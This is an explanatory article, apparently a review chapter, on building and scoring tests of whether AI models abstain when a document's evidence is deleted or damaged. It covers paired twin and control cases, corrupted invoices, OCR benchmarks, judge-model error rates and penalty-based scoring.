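Deletion is harder to verify when a model can search for evidence. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, a research assistant that answers questions from a laboratory's own collection of papers. The researchers tested it on 50 questions, each of which depends on one source paper. They asked each question twice, first with the full collection and then with a copy that lacked the 49 source papers. Before every run, they confirmed that all 49 papers were present in the full collection and absent from the copy. They also cut off internet access, because the deleted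 papers still exist on the web.

This nearly failed because of an ordinary software change. After the researchers wrote the recipe for the reduced copy, Munin gained a second search index, which held short passages from the papers and wasn't covered by the recipe. Munin could therefore still find passages from the deleted papers and answer questions that should have had no answer in the collection. The researchers noticed the problem, and every result they report comes from runs with both indexes reduced. If they had missed it, they would have marked correct answers as failures to abstain.

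A question may still be answerable after a check confirms that its source was deleted. With the source papers gone, each of the three models that Fischer and colleagues tested still answered about 2 of the 50 questions correctly, which the researchers attribute to related papers or the model's own memory. The label "unanswerable" is correct only if nothing else contains the fact. For example, a tester who deletes Nora's disability benefit from her application letter should also look for it in the subject line and on the attached form.

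### Questions that give themselves away

Deleting information from a problem can leave signs that something is missing. One example is "Ben buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 10. How many pencils does he have left?" Deleting everything before the question leaves only "How many pencils does he have left?", which is short and has a "he" that refers to nobody. A model could learn to abstain on anything that looks like a fragment without considering what information the answer requires. In Wagner's experiment, even a simple word count separated answerable from unanswerable questions surprisingly well. Deleting only the number 12 leaves "4 boxes of pencils", so the problem looks normal but still has no answer.

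Twins and controls reveal such habits because each habit fails on a different version. These are the results for Nora's three scenarios.

| What the model does | Twin | Ambiguous case | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "eligible" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Always abstains | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Abstains if any condition is unmentioned | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Abstains if the text looks cut short | Pass | Pass | Fail |
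| Applies the rule | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The fourth row shows why a twin alone isn't enough. The twin has 17 words and the ambiguous case has 13, so a model that reacts only to length gets both right. The same model wrongly abstains on the control, which has only 10 words. A tester should therefore give credit only when a model passes all three versions. A model that chose at random between "eligible" and abstaining would pass all three one time in eight.

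A model can still pass all three versions without understanding the rule if it answers "eligible" whenever the words "disability benefit" appear and abstains otherwise. To catch this, the tester needs a second set in which those words don't indicate the answer. Suppose Nora's household earns 17,000 euros and includes her three-year-old son, and she does *not* receive disability benefit. She is eligible through A and B. Deleting the mention of her son makes the ambiguous case, but the words "disability benefit" remain, so the model wrongly answers "eligible". Deleting only the sentence about the benefit makes the control, where Nora is still eligible but the model abstains. Each condition should decide the answer in some sets and be irrelevant in others, and some twins should have "not eligible" as their answer.

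Testers can also reduce the traces that deletion leaves by replacing the deleted sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as "Her flat is on the third floor", so that the text doesn't get shorter. MDCR's scenarios already include irrelevant facts, drawn from other documents. Another easy check is to hide the rule and see whether a model can still tell the ambiguous cases from the controls. Without the rule, the model has little basis for knowing which facts matter, so success well above chance suggests that the wording reveals which cases are ambiguous.

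The newer constructions could also use controls. For Munin, the control would be a collection with 49 unrelated papers removed, where the system should answer as before. MedAbstain may already contain some controls. If the annotators rated a deleted detail as irrelevant and the original answer still holds, the tester can relabel that question as answerable and keep it as a control.

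## How are damaged documents turned into test cases?

A tester can damage a page instead of deleting a sentence. The clean original supplies the correct answer and serves as the twin. Unlike a deletion, damage can leave misleading text on the page. A blurred 3 may look like an 8, and a cancelled price that has lost its strike-through looks like any other price.

### Damage to the image and damage to the structure

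Image damage, such as blur, stains or low contrast, makes marks hard to see. Structural damage leaves the characters clear but removes the context needed to interpret them, such as the column a number was in or the asterisk that linked it to a footnote. This usually happens when software converts pages into text. In each invoice damaged this way, the figures are readable, but at least two amounts could be correct.

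| Damage | What the invoice shows | Amounts that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | "Total 1,200" after a symbol that could be € or £ | 1,200 euros or 1,200 pounds |
| Occlusion | "We have [stain] your bill of 1,200 euros by 200 euros" | 1,000 or 1,400 euros |
| Low contrast | A total of 1,200 euros and a box for a 2 percent discount, with a tick that may have faded | 1,176 or 1,200 euros |
| Merged columns | Goods 1,200 and pallets 200, in one column headed "Charges Credits" | 1,400 or 1,000 euros |
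| Detached footnote | Delivery 300, installation 900, and "* Already paid" at the bottom, with no asterisk above | 900 or 300 euros |
| Lost minus sign | Goods 1,200 and "Adjustment 100" | 1,300 or 1,100 euros |
| Lost strike-through | "Repair 900 800" | 900 or 800 euros |
| Changed decimal mark | 1.200 kilograms at 2 euros per kilogram | 2.40 or 2,400 euros |

The meaning of "1.200" on the last invoice depends on where the supplier is, because it is 1.2 in Britain and twelve hundred in Germany.

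Strike-through is easy to lose because a PDF file stores it as a thin line drawn across the letters, separate from the text. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) tested plain text extraction on 126 passages with meaningful formatting. The software found 107 of the passages but none of the formatting. *ParseBench* (2026), a test of document conversion, checks strike-through and superscripts because losing them changes what a document means. For example, if a converter turns a superscript footnote number 1 after "1200" into ordinary text, the amount becomes 12001. *ParseBench-2* (2026) describes a similar problem in tables, where a heading that covered two columns shrinks to one and the cells after it shift to the left.

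The lost minus sign needs extra care because nothing on the page suggests it was ever there. A model that reads "Adjustment 100" and answers 1,300 euros has correctly reported what it received. If the tester assumes that printed figures are correct, only that answer fits the page, and failing the model would be unfair. The tester can make both amounts possible by leaving a smudge where the sign was, or by saying in the instructions that the conversion software sometimes drops minus signs. The orphaned footnote and the line with two prices already give the model a reason for doubt.

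### What existing table tests measure

The closest published test of structural damage measures whether models can repair the damage. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) made 506 damaged versions of 316 tables from an existing question set. They changed the structure in 265 of them, for instance by shifting a column down, merging cells or inserting footnote markers. They changed the content in the other 241, for instance by turning a 5 into an S or 2,345.65 into 2.345,65.

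When given the table as text and a tool for running code, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 87.6 percent of questions correctly on the clean tables and 78.9 percent on the damaged ones, while GPT-5.4 fell from 84.0 to 65.0 percent. Instructions about possible damage raised the scores on damaged tables to 84.5 and 74.1 percent, respectively. When columns had slipped downwards, accuracy was still only 57.4 percent in the best setup. The models tended to treat damaged tables as sound, or to discard odd entries instead of putting them back in place.

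Dutta and colleagues used only damage that preserves the original answer, so every question could still be answered. A tester can often turn such a case into an abstention test by damaging it slightly more. Suppose an invoice lists four items and the price column has slipped down by one row. If all four prices are there, in order, the reader can move them back up. If one price is also missing, it could belong to any of the four items, so the second item might cost the first surviving price, the second surviving price or an unknown amount. The table with all four prices makes a good control because it looks just as damaged but still has an answer.

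Decimal marks work the same way. In "2.345,65" the comma must be the decimal mark, so the number is still clear. The period in "1.200" could be a decimal mark or a thousands separator.

*DOCR-Inspector* (2025), which evaluates document conversion, prompts a language model to create table errors. For errors in cell contents, the prompt specifies one change in a table with fewer than five cells and three to five in a table with more than 20. An abstention test should include only the change that creates the ambiguity.

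### From a clean page to a damaged case

1. *Start with a clean original.* Pick an invoice with a known total and write down the question. A page generated from data is easiest to work with, because the tester already knows where every character sits.
2. *Locate the characters the answer depends on.* On the damaged invoice from earlier, this is the hundreds digit.
3. *Damage them at several severities and record the random seed.* A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. The same seed produces the same specks in the same places.
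4. *Check that nothing else gives the answer away.* The total might follow from the line items, or appear again in words, on the payment slip or in the file name. A PDF can also hold the digit as text underneath the stain, so the tester should save the page as a plain image.
5. *Store the clean twin and add a control.* For the control, put the same stain over the supplier's phone number. A model that abstains whenever it sees a stain will fail.

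In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) give settings for step 3 that are exact enough to copy. They gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, then damaged one of the two to see whether the models would rely more on the other.

| Level | Damage to the image | Characters altered in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | None |
| Light | Blur of radius 1 | 8 percent |
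| Moderate | Blur of radius 2, then noise with standard deviation 15 | 18 percent |
| Heavy | Blur of radius 3, noise with standard deviation 25, contrast multiplied by 0.7 | 35 percent |

The Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the noise adds a random amount to each pixel. In the text, the program picks characters at random, deletes half of them on average and replaces the rest with random letters or digits. It leaves spaces unchanged. Image number *i* gets the seed 42 + *i*, so every model receives the same damage. Keeping the damaged files is still worthwhile, because a later version of the image software might produce different noise from the same seed.

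Using these settings unchanged would produce many bad abstention cases, because random damage often misses the characters that matter. At the heavy level, each character has a 65 percent chance of surviving, so all four digits of a total survive with probability 0.65⁴, or about 18 percent. That probability is 45 percent at the moderate level and 72 percent at the light level. When all four digits survive, the model can still read the total.

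The text damage can also create false totals. If the program replaces the 2 in "1200" with a 7, the page shows 1700. If it deletes a zero, the page shows 120. Neither looks damaged, so a model has no reason to abstain. This didn't matter to Ghosh and colleagues, who asked for a single answer and say they did not test abstention. Someone who does test abstention should damage the digit that determines the answer and leave a visible gap, as in "1,?00".

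The same setting can also do very different amounts of damage. A blur of radius 3 may wipe out small print but barely affect a large heading. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also measured severity by how far a model's accuracy fell when it had only the damaged source.

The amount of misread text on a page is a weak predictor of whether a question about it can still be answered. In *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) blurred 4,013 images and asked 7,000 questions about the text in them. They compared two systems that first convert the image into characters, which is called *optical character recognition* (OCR). The system with the higher character error rate (46 percent against 42) answered more questions correctly (57.5 percent against 42.8). Vatsi and colleagues explain that losing a product name or a number hurts far more than small errors elsewhere, and that context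 sometimes makes up for misread text. Step 4 therefore has to consider the particular question.

Artificial damage also probably reduces accuracy less than real damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) simulated poor scans of clean documents and read them with Tesseract, a widely used OCR program. The share of correct answers fell from 82.5 to 24.4 percent. With Tesseract on real scans, it was only 17.6 percent. The two sets contained different documents, so the comparison is rough, but it supports including some real scans. The supplier's own copy may serve as the clean twin of a real scan.

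### Who decides that a character is unreadable?

A digit covered by a black box is clearly unreadable, but someone has to judge whether a blurred digit is still legible. He, Zhang and colleagues faced this problem in *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) when they built KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of damaged identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions with 400 test items.

The researchers drew on three sources. They took 100 questions from OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. They also used WildReceipt, a collection of receipts, and had language models write the questions. For the third source, they used an image generator to make 200 templates of cards and documents, then added fictional personal details. In the OCRBench and WildReceipt images, software located each character of the answer and GPT-4o put the characters in reading order. The researchers then applied random damage and sorted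 the characters into three classes.

- *Clear characters*, which the model should copy exactly.
- *Partly hidden characters that a person could still recognise*, which the model should mark as damaged and include in its final answer.
- *Unrecognisable characters*, which the model should replace with a space.

Their example is the word "Beautiful" with the *e* partly covered and the *t* and *i* fully covered. The correct output keeps the *e* and leaves two spaces, as in "Beau&nbsp;&nbsp;ful". Most readers would fill in the missing letters at once, since no other common English word fits, but they are testing whether a model reports only what is visible. Gardella et al. (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, make a similar distinction for historical documents. They count mistaking an *e* for a *c* as an ordinary reading error, but a plausible word with no visible basis as a hallucination.

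An abstention test instead checks whether the evidence settles the answer. A model asked which word is on the page should answer "Beautiful", because the spelling makes the word clear and abstaining would be unnecessary. Spelling can't help recover two covered digits in an identity number, so the two tests agree in that case.

KIE-HVQA scores the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text separately, then averages the results. The score compares the model's text with the expected text:

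similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. On the damaged invoice, the expected text would be "1,&nbsp;00", with a space for the hidden digit. The guess "1,200" is one replacement away from those five characters, so it scores 0.8 on the final text, while "The hundreds digit is unreadable" scores close to zero. The measure suits transcription, but for a payment it wrongly rewards guessing over reporting that the digit is unreadable.

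He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on damaged documents, and it averaged 58.05 out of 100. They claim an improvement of about 28 points over GPT-4o, which scored 30.21. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o, and even in the original comparison Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than GPT-4o, at 35.03. The trained model kept its ordinary reading ability, scoring nearly the same as its starting model on three standard OCR tasks.

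The gap may reflect the answer format as much as reading ability. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 on clear characters but 36.1 on unclear ones, which would be strange if the scores measured reading ability alone. The trained model had practised this kind of output and the others had not. The published results also list identical figures in every column for a small and a large version of Qwen2.5-VL, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

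A more serious problem is that the labels depend partly on models' judgments. To decide whether a damaged character was visible, He and colleagues showed it to several models, including a GPT model and the largest Qwen2.5-VL. "Unrecognisable" may therefore mean only that those models failed to recognise it, and a more capable model that reads the character correctly would lose points for inventing it. Qwen2.5-VL was also one of the models tested, so it helped make the labels it was scored against. The paper also mentions manual verification, but a tester would want to know how often people disagreed with the models.

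*RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of reading Indian outpatient prescriptions, has people judge legibility. Two annotators independently marked each field as Clear, Partial, Blur or Not Visible, and they agreed 96 percent of the time. A reviewer settled the disagreements without knowing which annotations were whose. The benchmark counts a fabrication when a model fills in a Not Visible field, and a miss when it leaves blank a Partial or Blur field, which the annotators judged recoverable. Human labels can also become outdated when better readers appear, but they do not depend on the models under test.

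### Why accuracy under damage is not enough

Many tests that use damaged documents measure only how many questions a model still answers correctly. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) presents OCR-Robust, which has 812 questions in two parts: 482 on documents, receipts, handwriting and similar material, and 330 on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

Cheng and colleagues tried 18 kinds of damage on six models and kept five: glass blur (as if seen through textured glass), motion blur, elastic deformation, shifted colours and snow. They applied each at three severities, making 15 damaged versions of every image, and fixed the random seed for each sample. They then tested 18 systems using three measures.

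- *Relative corruption retention* (RCR) is accuracy on damaged images divided by accuracy on clean ones, averaged over the 15 conditions. Each ratio counts as at most 1.
- *Worst-case retention* (WCR) is the same ratio for the condition with the lowest accuracy.
- The *corruption robustness index* (CRI) combines them with clean accuracy: CRI = ∛(clean accuracy × RCR × WCR).

On the charts, tables and diagrams, GPT-5.2 had a clean accuracy of 0.718, an RCR of 0.876 and a WCR of 0.717. Its CRI, the cube root of the product of these three scores, was 0.767. With this formula, one very bad condition lowers the CRI even when the average is high.

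| System | Clean accuracy, charts and tables part | WCR | Accuracy in the worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2 percent | 0.624 | 48.8 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 percent | 0.717 | 51.5 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 percent | 0.860 | 61.5 percent |

The system with the best clean score thus did worst of these three when each faced the damage that hurt it most. Across all systems, average worst-case retention was 0.826 on the first part and 0.676 on the second, probably because charts and tables depend on finer visual details. In a small trial with GPT-5.1, pixelation and snow together lowered accuracy by nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

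None of this shows whether a model abstains when it should. OCR-Robust tells the model to give only the answer, so abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong number. Cheng and colleagues also left out pixelation, although it caused the largest average drop, because it made characters unrecognisable and the task effectively unsolvable. That was sensible for their purpose, but an abstention test should include those images.

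Scoring by accuracy also rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. Suppose the hundreds digit is unreadable on 40 of 100 damaged invoices, and two models read the other 60 correctly. If one model abstains on the 40, it scores 60 percent, while a model that guesses gets about four of them right by luck and scores about 64 percent, despite producing about 36 wrong payments.

*Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) avoids this by making refusal the correct outcome for 1,600 of its 1,800 tasks. Two of its eight kinds of faulty task use blurred or covered evidence, and the others include false premises and missing facts. The remaining 200 tasks are valid and are used to detect models that refuse too readily. People checked every task and corrected 7 percent of them. GPT-5 recognised only 15.4 percent of the faulty tasks by default, but 84.4 percent when prompted to check whether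 a task was possible. These figures cover all eight kinds of fault, so they don't show how well GPT-5 recognises damaged evidence in particular, but they do show a failure that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

Testing several levels of damage can show whether abstention rises as accuracy falls. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested this with images in fog and under water. In fog with 7.8 metres of visibility, four small models chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85 to 97 percent of questions. A fifth model chose it on 96 percent of questions about *clear* images, so its abstentions had little to do with the fog.

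### Detecting a misreading from inside the model

A model may misread a number and give no sign of doubt in its answer. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of error inside the model instead. Language models process their input in a series of layers, and each layer passes on long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. Yao and colleagues trained small classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. Their best design trains one probe per layer and has the five most accurate vote on whether the model should abstain.

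They tested this on two open models and four sets of questions about text in images and videos. They measured *abstention accuracy*, the share of cases in which the system either lets a correct answer through or withholds a wrong one. They report an average improvement of 7.6 percent over the best earlier method. The lead over the strongest competing method for each model was smaller, at 75.0 versus 72.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 72.7 versus 71.4 percent for Gemma 3. The strongest signals generally came from the middle layers, which suggests that information about a model's uncertainty can be lost by the time it answers.

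Yao and colleagues also tested probes on kinds of uncertainty that were absent from the training data, including white boxes over the text and added image noise. Average abstention accuracy was 82.5 percent. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because if damage makes most answers wrong, a probe that always abstains also scores well. Testing the probes on undamaged copies of the same documents would show whether they also abstain when the text is readable.

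Hidden-state probes did worse on a different set of questions from the one they were trained on. Probes trained and tested on a broad OCR collection reached 78.9 percent with Qwen2.5-VL, but probes trained on charts, maps and web pages reached only 50.1 percent on the same collection. Asking the model five times and comparing its answers reached 70.9 percent there. A company that wants to use probes on invoices should therefore train and test them on invoices. It also needs access to the model's internal states, which providers of commercial models rarely give.

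A signal that predicts wrong answers may not show whether the answer can be determined from the page, as Wagner found for confidence scores. Suppose a model misreads a legible 1,200 as 1,700 and a probe makes it abstain. The probe has prevented a wrong payment, which Yao and colleagues would rightly count as a success, but a test with twins would count the abstention as avoidable.

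## How is an abstention recognised and scored?

Before scoring a reply, a tester has to determine whether the model abstained, and models can phrase an abstention in many ways. Testers mostly use one of three methods: they require the model to write a specific marker when it abstains, check the reply for telltale phrases from a list, or have a second model judge it.

### Markers, phrase lists and judges

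A program can find a marker without error, but it scores a good abstention without the marker as a wrong answer, as with the boxed phrase described earlier. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) has models put "I don't know" between sets of number signs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) has a model write exactly "IDK" and counts empty and cut-off replies as errors. An abstention test should also count these replies as errors, because a model has to state that it is abstaining.

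A structured field may not match the text beside it. In Munin, the research assistant that Fischer and colleagues built, search tools label their results "resolved", "not_found" or "thin_evidence", but the language model still decides whether to answer. A tester who read only the label might record an abstention when the user received a number.

Phrase lists don't require replies in a special format, but they miss many abstentions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, asked small open models short factual questions and told them to abstain when unsure. One detector counted a reply as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a listed phrase. According to a judging model, 12.7 percent of replies abstained in the first sentence and another 7.7 percent abstained without such a phrase there, so the list missed more than a third of the abstentions. On 240 replies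 with human-checked labels, two judging models graded 97.1 and 95.4 percent correctly, while a program that combined the phrase list with a search for known answers graded 83.8 percent correctly.

AbstentionBench uses a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as its judge. Kirichenko and colleagues adapted the judge's prompt from earlier work. The prompt defines abstention and describes seven situations, such as missing context, ambiguity and false premises, with examples of what does and doesn't count in each. The judge receives the question, any reference answers, a label for whether the tested model should abstain, and that model's reply. It answers only "Yes" or "No". Inspect Evals, the UK government's collection of AI tests, reuses this judge in its version of the benchmark.

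This is how the detectors would probably read four replies about the damaged invoice.

| Reply | Marker "IDK" | Phrase in first sentence | AbstentionBench judge | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "IDK" | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains | Abstains |
| "A stain hides the hundreds digit." | Answers | Answers | Abstains | Abstains |
| "I'm not sure, but the total is 1,200 euros." | Answers | Abstains | Unclear | Answers |
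| "The total is 1,200 euros, but please verify." | Answers | Answers | Unclear | Answers |

### A hedge followed by an answer

Published rubrics differ on the last two replies. Kirichenko and colleagues tell the judge that a direct answer is not an abstention if it comes "without sufficiently expressing caveats or uncertainty", so the judge must decide how much doubt is sufficient. For facts that change over time, they accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer as an abstention. In contrast, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats everything except its marker as an attempt to answer.

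*I-CALM* (2026) separates the two parts of such a reply. The model can write "I don't know" in the answer field and put its best guess, with its confidence in that guess, in a second field. This suits research because it records both the abstention and the guess. In an accounts department, it would be safe only if the payment software ignored the second field.

Models that reason at length before replying raise a similar problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found that these models often express doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite final answer. The benchmark normally judges only the final reply, which is sensible because the user acts on it.

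For the invoices, a workable rule is to count a reply as an answer if a clerk could take a single amount from it and pay, even if the reply includes caveats. "The total is 1,200 euros, but please verify" then fails on the damaged invoice and passes on its twin. The tester should also remove the "should abstain" label from the judge's prompt. A judge given the label might classify the same sentence as an abstention on the damaged invoice and as an answer on the twin. A model that added "please verify" to every reply would then get full marks.

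### What a 12 percent error rate does

Kirichenko and colleagues had people label 300 replies from two models. They used half of the replies to refine the judge. On the other half, the judge agreed with the human labels 88 percent of the time. Because that half contained only about 150 replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82 to 92 percent.

On 100 test cases, a judge like this gives about 12 wrong verdicts. That may be tolerable when one model scores 40 and another 80, but it makes a release gate useless. Even if a model handled all 100 cases perfectly, the chance that the judge would pass every one is 0.88^100, or about three in a million, assuming its mistakes are independent. Comparing two releases is also difficult. If the new version behaves as well as the old one but words its replies differently, about 21 verdicts would change (100 × 2 × 0.88 × 0.12). In practice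 a judge probably repeats many of its mistakes on similar replies, so fewer verdicts would change, but a wrong pass could then recur in release after release.

The mistakes don't cancel out either. The published figures imply that the judge recognises 83 percent of abstentions and mistakes about 9 percent of answers for abstentions. Suppose a perfect model faces 50 damaged invoices and their 50 twins. The judge would credit it with about 41 correct abstentions instead of 50, and would report four or five avoidable ones that never happened. If the tester knows both rates, the true abstention rate *a* follows from the measured rate *m*:

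*a* = (*m* − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09)

A measured rate of 53.4 percent therefore corresponds to a true rate of 60 percent. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which of the 100 verdicts were wrong.

A larger judge may not be much more accurate. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 89 percent of the time, hardly more often than the small model. It rarely labelled an answer as an abstention, but it identified only 77 percent of the abstentions.

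The remedy is to validate the judge on the fixtures themselves. The tester collects replies to each fixture from several models, adds some awkward ones written by hand, and has two people label them all. As in AbstentionBench, the tester should refine the judge on one set of replies and measure its accuracy on another. If the judge makes no mistakes on 300 fresh replies, its true error rate on replies like these is probably below 1 percent.

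With a fixture, the judge can also answer a much easier question than "Is this an abstention?" For the damaged invoice, the judge only has to decide whether the reply commits to one total. Sometimes a program can do the check without a judge. Fischer and colleagues asked Munin about 300 papers that don't exist, then checked for invented sources by comparing the identifiers in its replies with the list of papers in the collection.

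*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.88 between GPT-4o's scores and human scores on 300 samples, covering both correctness and abstention. Correlation differs from the percentage of samples on which the scores agree. For yes-or-no labels that split evenly, with equal errors in both directions, a correlation of 0.88 would mean 94 percent agreement, while 88 percent agreement would give a correlation of 0.76.

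### From verdicts to scores

Once the verdicts are reliable, every reply falls into one of four groups.

| | Evidence settles the question | Evidence does not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers | Right or wrong answer | Guess |
| Model holds back | Avoidable abstention | Correct abstention |

Abstaining here includes giving a conditional answer, asking the user a question or escalating, if the case allows it. *Abstention recall* is the share of unsettled cases on which the model abstains. *Abstention precision* is the share of its abstentions that were correct. The *avoidable abstention rate* is the share of settled cases on which it abstains. Some papers use "precision" differently. Fischer and colleagues, for example, use it for the share of answers given that are right, which is 1 minus the selective risk.

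Suppose a model is given 50 unsettled invoices and their 50 twins, and answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. These invented results show the effect of raising the threshold.

| | Answers everything | Threshold 60% | Threshold 90% | Answers nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins: right answers | 42 | 36 | 24 | 0 |
| Twins: wrong answers | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Twins: avoidable abstentions | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
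| Unsettled: guesses | 50 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Unsettled: correct abstentions | 0 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Abstention recall | 0% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Abstention precision | undefined | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| Avoidable abstention rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Coverage | 100% | 55% | 30% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 58% | 35% | 20% | undefined |

The last two rows give the *risk-coverage curve*, which plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. A lower curve means fewer errors for the same number of answers. Comparing models at equal coverage, as Moon does, separates the choice of which questions to answer from the choice of how many.

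When the model answers everything, it gets eight twins wrong. At the 60 percent threshold it abstains on four of those eight, so four of its ten avoidable abstentions prevented wrong answers. They still count as avoidable, but they did less harm than wrong answers would have.

The model that abstains on every input has perfect recall, and its F1 score of 67 percent is not far below the 74 percent of the model with the 60 percent threshold. But it fails all 50 twins. The clearest score is therefore the number of pairs in which the model answers the twin correctly and abstains on the unsettled version. Models that always abstain or always answer score zero. The tester has to count these pairs directly, because 36 right answers and 35 correct abstentions could mean anywhere from 21 to 35 complete pairs.

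hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), a practitioner's guide, recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions but says the exact proportion isn't critical. This holds for recall but not for precision. If only 50 of 1,000 invoices are unsettled, the model with the 60 percent threshold abstains correctly on 35 and avoidably on 190. Its precision drops from 78 to 16 percent although its behaviour is the same. The avoidable abstention rate stays at 20 percent, which makes it the better figure for predicting how many unnecessary cases will reach human reviewers.

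### Why wrong answers need a penalty

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else rewards guessing. Even a guess at the damaged invoice with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that abstaining is never the best choice under this rule. Of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

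Subtracting points for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model is right with probability *p*, answering earns on average

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the tester sets *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

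*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

At *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80 percent sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70 percent sure loses 0.2. The OpenAI paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. The penalty is 9 at *t* = 0.9, which is the threshold Chow's rule gives when a mistake costs ten times as much as a clerk's check.

Scoring schemes can use different points and still set the same confidence threshold, *t*, for answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives 1 − *t* for a right answer, −*t* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which are the scores 1, −*t*/(1 − *t*) and 0 multiplied by 1 − *t*. Moon's prompts give 1, 0 and *t*, which are the paper's scores with *t* added to each.

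For the invented results above, one point per right answer gives scores of 42, 36, 24 and 0, so answering everything looks best. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, the scores are −132, −21, 6 and 0, and the 90 percent threshold scores highest.

A penalty cannot replace the list of acceptable outcomes. On the conditional invoice, "1,176 euros" is a guess even if it is right 95 percent of the time, so the fixture should fail it. A scale with a 3-point penalty would instead reward that guess on average. Penalties are more useful for gaps in the model's knowledge, such as the Portuguese tax rate, where you can't tell from the document whether the model should answer.

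OpenAI proposes stating the threshold and penalty in the prompt, as some exams do in their instructions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) instead applies a 4-point penalty during scoring and doesn't mention it in the prompt, in order to measure how products behave as shipped. Keeping the penalty out of the prompt is the better choice for a regression test, unless the real system's prompt states one.

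Stating a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When told to abstain below 75 percent confidence, all 12 scored worse than a model that always abstained. Average abstention fell by 5.5 points when the stated threshold rose from 50 to 90 percent, though it should have increased. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in an earlier OpenAI test abstained more as the threshold rose, although they also scored worse than a model that always abstained at 75 and 90 percent.

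### The prompt changes the abstention rate

The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", average abstention at the 75 percent threshold rose from 20 to 91 percent. Other wordings of the same rule gave rates between 10 and 35 percent. A marker therefore makes abstention easy to detect but can greatly change how often models abstain.

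Offering "Unknown" as an option can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 logic problems whose answer was either true or false. Adding "Unknown" to the options lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose it on 34.5 percent of problems that had an answer. They chose it 85.1 percent of the time on a separate set where it was correct, so they could still tell the two kinds of problem apart fairly well. The same change lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on multiple-choice questions with four options.

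Replacing "Unknown" with a random word worked almost as well. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that models imitate the form of abstention. It could also mean that an unsure model chooses any non-answer the prompt allows.

Ling and colleagues then removed the option to abstain and repeated the problems on which the models had used it. The models got about 66 percent right. Guessing between true and false would give 50 percent, so the researchers estimated that the models could answer only about a third of these problems without guessing. Abstaining on that third was unnecessary, but many of the other abstentions may have reflected genuine uncertainty.

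An abstention rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt. The tester should use the real system's prompt and store its exact text with each fixture, including the standing instructions, answer options and output format. The same prompt should be used unchanged for the ambiguous case, its twin and its control. If the company's software has an "insufficient evidence" field, the test needs that field too, but adding one just to simplify scoring would mean testing a different system. After any later edit to the prompt, even a request for shorter replies, the tester should rerun all the tests. With the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", one model that Moon had trained to abstain answered over 90 percent of questions, up from 1 percent.

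## Do current models abstain where they should?

Most models still answer many questions they should leave open. In two recent experiments, models initially abstained on only 18 to 53 percent of unanswerable questions. Better instructions and extra training raised these rates considerably, but also made models abstain more often when they didn't need to. Much of this work builds on AbstentionBench, a large 2025 collection.

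### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those with at least some questions on which a model should abstain. Their benchmark has 20 datasets, including three they made, and over 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted these into six scenarios, shown here with invented examples about invoices.

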